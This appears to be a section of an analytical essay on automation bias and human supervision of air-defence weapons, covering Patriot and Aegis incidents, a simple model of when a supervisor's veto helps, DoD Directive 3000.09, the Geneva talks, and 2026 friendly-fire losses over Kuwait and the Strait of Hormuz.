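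This kind of trust is usually called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of it: errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, as happened with Patriot.

The Army responded by adding checks before firing and teaching crews how to question Patriot's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that courses were not much longer, that operators still left their posts before becoming expert, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

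### When a veto helps

A supervisor can also make the opposite mistake and stop a shot at a real missile. Suppose a supervisor vetoes a fraction q of the shots at harmless tracks and a fraction s of the shots at real threats. If the system would fire at F harmless tracks and T real threats, the supervisor does more good than harm when

qF × C_f > sT × C_m

As before, C_f and C_m are the costs of a false alarm and a missed threat. This table uses the earlier classifier and 1,000 tracks, and assumes that the supervisor stops 60 per cent of the wrong shots and 5 per cent of the right ones.

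| | Peacetime | Battle |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats the system would fire at | About 1 | 99 |
| Harmless tracks it would fire at | About 10 | 9 |
| Wrong shots the supervisor stops | 6 | 5.4 |
| Right shots the supervisor stops | 0.05 | 5 |

If firing a wrong shot and stopping a right one are equally bad, the supervisor is very useful in peacetime but makes almost no difference in battle. A less alert supervisor, who caught only 10 per cent of the wrong shots in battle and still stopped 5 per cent of the right ones, would do more harm than good.

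These percentages are invented, but the pattern fits Hawley's advice. He supports near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm a crew that trusts the machine too little. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the machine and when to check it, which requires practice on difficult cases.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Patriot and Aegis have a similar range of modes. Kahn and her co-authors, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the two systems to see what difference an organisation makes.

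The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and its training encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, though, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved a shot at a wrongly identified track. Hawley says the batteries were in automatic mode when they shot down the F/A-18, so this probably refers to the Tornado. If so, a person approved the shot at the Tornado but not the one at the F/A-18, and both losses resulted from a false classification.

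The Navy tended to rely on people. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty, but it also told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they had received no correct reply. Sailors who doubted the equipment could therefore still fire on a friendly aircraft.

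Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk, and cite the *Vincennes*, whose crew disregarded accurate data. They overstate the evidence by writing that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian, since the system recorded only the airliner's climb and an IFF code that military aircraft also use. Their main point still holds, because crews can disregard correct information from a system as well as trust incorrect information.

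In December 2024, a month after the paper appeared, *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter, and Navy investigators partly blamed too much reliance on the ship's technology. That makes the contrast between the services less clear. Two systems and a few accidents can't prove that culture caused the difference, especially since Patriot batteries and Aegis ships face different traffic. But the comparison does show that a system's mode setting is a poor guide to how closely people check the machine.

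### Is the control real?

Bode and Watts argue in their 2021 paper on air defence that operators often have only nominal control. In their view, meaningful control requires a person to understand how a weapon selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, to know enough about the surrounding situation, and to be able to question the weapon's choice of target. Automation has gradually taken over the work that gave operators this knowledge. Bode and Watts also worry that governments will come to accept nominal control as normal and then apply the same standard to newer weapons.

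Patriot closely fits their description. The Army required "positive human control", but Hawley reports that nobody clearly defined the term and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

The main argument that people still control these systems is that they exercise that control before the attack. Engineers decide what the system can treat as a target, testers look for mistakes, and a captain approves the doctrine statements and picks the mode. On this view, people who do this carefully have made a real decision, even if the computer fires in half a second. The argument works well for a sea-skimming missile far from civilian traffic, because nearly anything that meets a strict rule there is a missile, but it works badly when the situation changes after the decision, as when a friendly aircraft's transponder fails.

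Advance control also depends on thorough design and testing. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects once they were in use, and four said that their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The ten projects included tools for surveillance and decision-making as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the survey is weak evidence about Phalanx or Aegis. But it suggests that advance control, like supervision by a bored operator, can exist in name only.

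The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A person at the console can correct for what the designers did not foresee, but only with enough time and training. When there is too little time, as with the 1,000 m/s missile, better rules and tests will prevent more mistakes than adding another supervisor.

### American policy and the talks in Geneva

American policy accepts supervision as a safeguard for ship defences. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is meant to reduce failures in weapons with autonomous functions. Its general standard requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

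The directive's waiver exempts supervised guns on crewed ships from two senior reviews, one before development starts and one before units receive the weapon. It also covers weapons that defend a base with people in it. The waiver applies only to defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and the directive still requires testing and training.

Part of the reasoning is that a mass attack leaves little time. Limiting these weapons to targeting objects should also make a fatal mistake less likely, but an aircraft is an object and may have people in it. The directive doesn't say how many seconds make an attack time-critical, so the waiver could apply even when a subsonic missile leaves a crew more than a minute to decide.

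Patriot guarding an occupied base under human supervision would seem to qualify too, although supervision did not save either aircraft in 2003. The waiver therefore depends on supervision but includes no measure of how well it works. It would be useful to also require tests of whether ordinary crews, at the end of a long watch, can recognise and stop a wrong engagement.

The June presidential memorandum that CSIS described gave 90 days to update the directive, until September 3, 2026. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary about the dangers of shortening testing or limiting human judgement. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous or AI-enabled systems (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

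In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The article adds that some weapons can already operate autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them. A policy change could therefore remove the need for human approval without any change to the weapon.

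No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group had until the convention's review conference in late 2026 to work out what a new agreement might contain. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others accept. Its drafts would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest, for example by limiting what they target and where and how long they operate. A close-in gun that fires only at missiles near its own ship would probably be regulated rather than banned.

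### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

During the Iran war, three American F-15E fighters went down during an Iranian attack shortly after 7 a.m. in Kuwait on March 2, 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. All six crew members ejected safely. The incident tested an assumption behind many proposals for controlling autonomous weapons, that having a person decide when to fire will prevent the worst identification errors.

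Later reports pointed to a pilot rather than a ground system such as Patriot, which the phrase "air defences" had suggested. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), an American official told the Wall Street Journal that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. A second official said that several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before.

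An unauthenticated video appears to show the F/A-18 close enough for its pilot to see the target. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (TWZ, 2026), a former F/A-18 pilot who watched the video explains how such a shot works. When the pilot selects a heat-seeking missile, the radar finds and tracks a target almost at once. The aircraft points the missile's seeker at that target and displays a cue to shoot if the missile can reach it. The pilot presses the trigger to fire. The cue indicates only that the target is within reach, so the pilot still has to decide whose aircraft it is.

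The former pilot could imagine one accidental launch but not three. That objection would be strong if the pilot who fired had checked each jet separately. With a 1 in 100 chance of misidentifying each jet, a pilot would misidentify all three only once in a million times. But if the pilot had already concluded that the whole group was Iranian, perhaps because a ground controller said so, all three shots would follow from a single mistake, and the chance would stay near 1 in 100.

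People have misidentified targets even after looking at them. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots visually identified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq as hostile and shot them down, killing 26 people.

The cause of the shootdowns over Kuwait remains unsettled. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ruled out enemy fire and that Kuwait opened its own investigation. In October the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the jets only as lost to friendly fire. Neither government appears to have published its findings. If the reports about the pilot are right, human control over firing failed three times within minutes.

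### The F-16 lost on December 4

The second case is weaker evidence. An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, and a drone boat rescued its pilot off Oman. According to a Fox News report carried by Rzeczpospolita's *Czy USA zestrzeliły własny F-16 nad cieśniną Ormuz?*, the F-16 was one of two aircraft intercepting Iranian drones. At about the same time, Iran fired an anti-aircraft missile at an American drone nearby.

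American officials at first suspected that the missile had brought down the F-16. Their suspicion may have increased the pressure on President Trump to retaliate, according to *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz* (Lee, 2026). Iran denied responsibility and blamed another F-16. Two days later, CENTCOM preliminarily assessed that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The Pentagon had just adopted "incorrect targeting" to replace "friendly fire", according to the Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026).

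The statement does not identify the other aircraft or say whether a person chose the F-16 as a target. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether anything even hit the jet. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the leading theory was that a second F-16 shot it down. In that case, a pilot probably pressed a trigger but may have been aiming at a drone. A heat-seeking missile can home on the wrong source, much as the Patriot interceptor homed on the F/A-18 in 2003. The full investigation would have to determine whether the pilot made a mistake or the missile went to the wrong target.

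Intercepting drones makes either mistake more likely. A fighter flying at 200 m/s closes on a 50 m/s drone at 150 m/s. If it starts 3 km behind, the pilot has 20 seconds to identify the drone, fire and turn away, often with other aircraft nearby. An American official told CNN that near misses between friendly forces were common in the strait because defenders had to get so close to the drones and missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*.

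Those near misses may also be the best evidence for leaving the decision to fire to a person. When a pilot recognises a friendly aircraft and holds fire, there is no wreck and usually no news report, so a list of shootdowns leaves out the cases where human judgement worked. Some of the near misses in the strait may have ended safely because someone looked again, and others because a missile missed.
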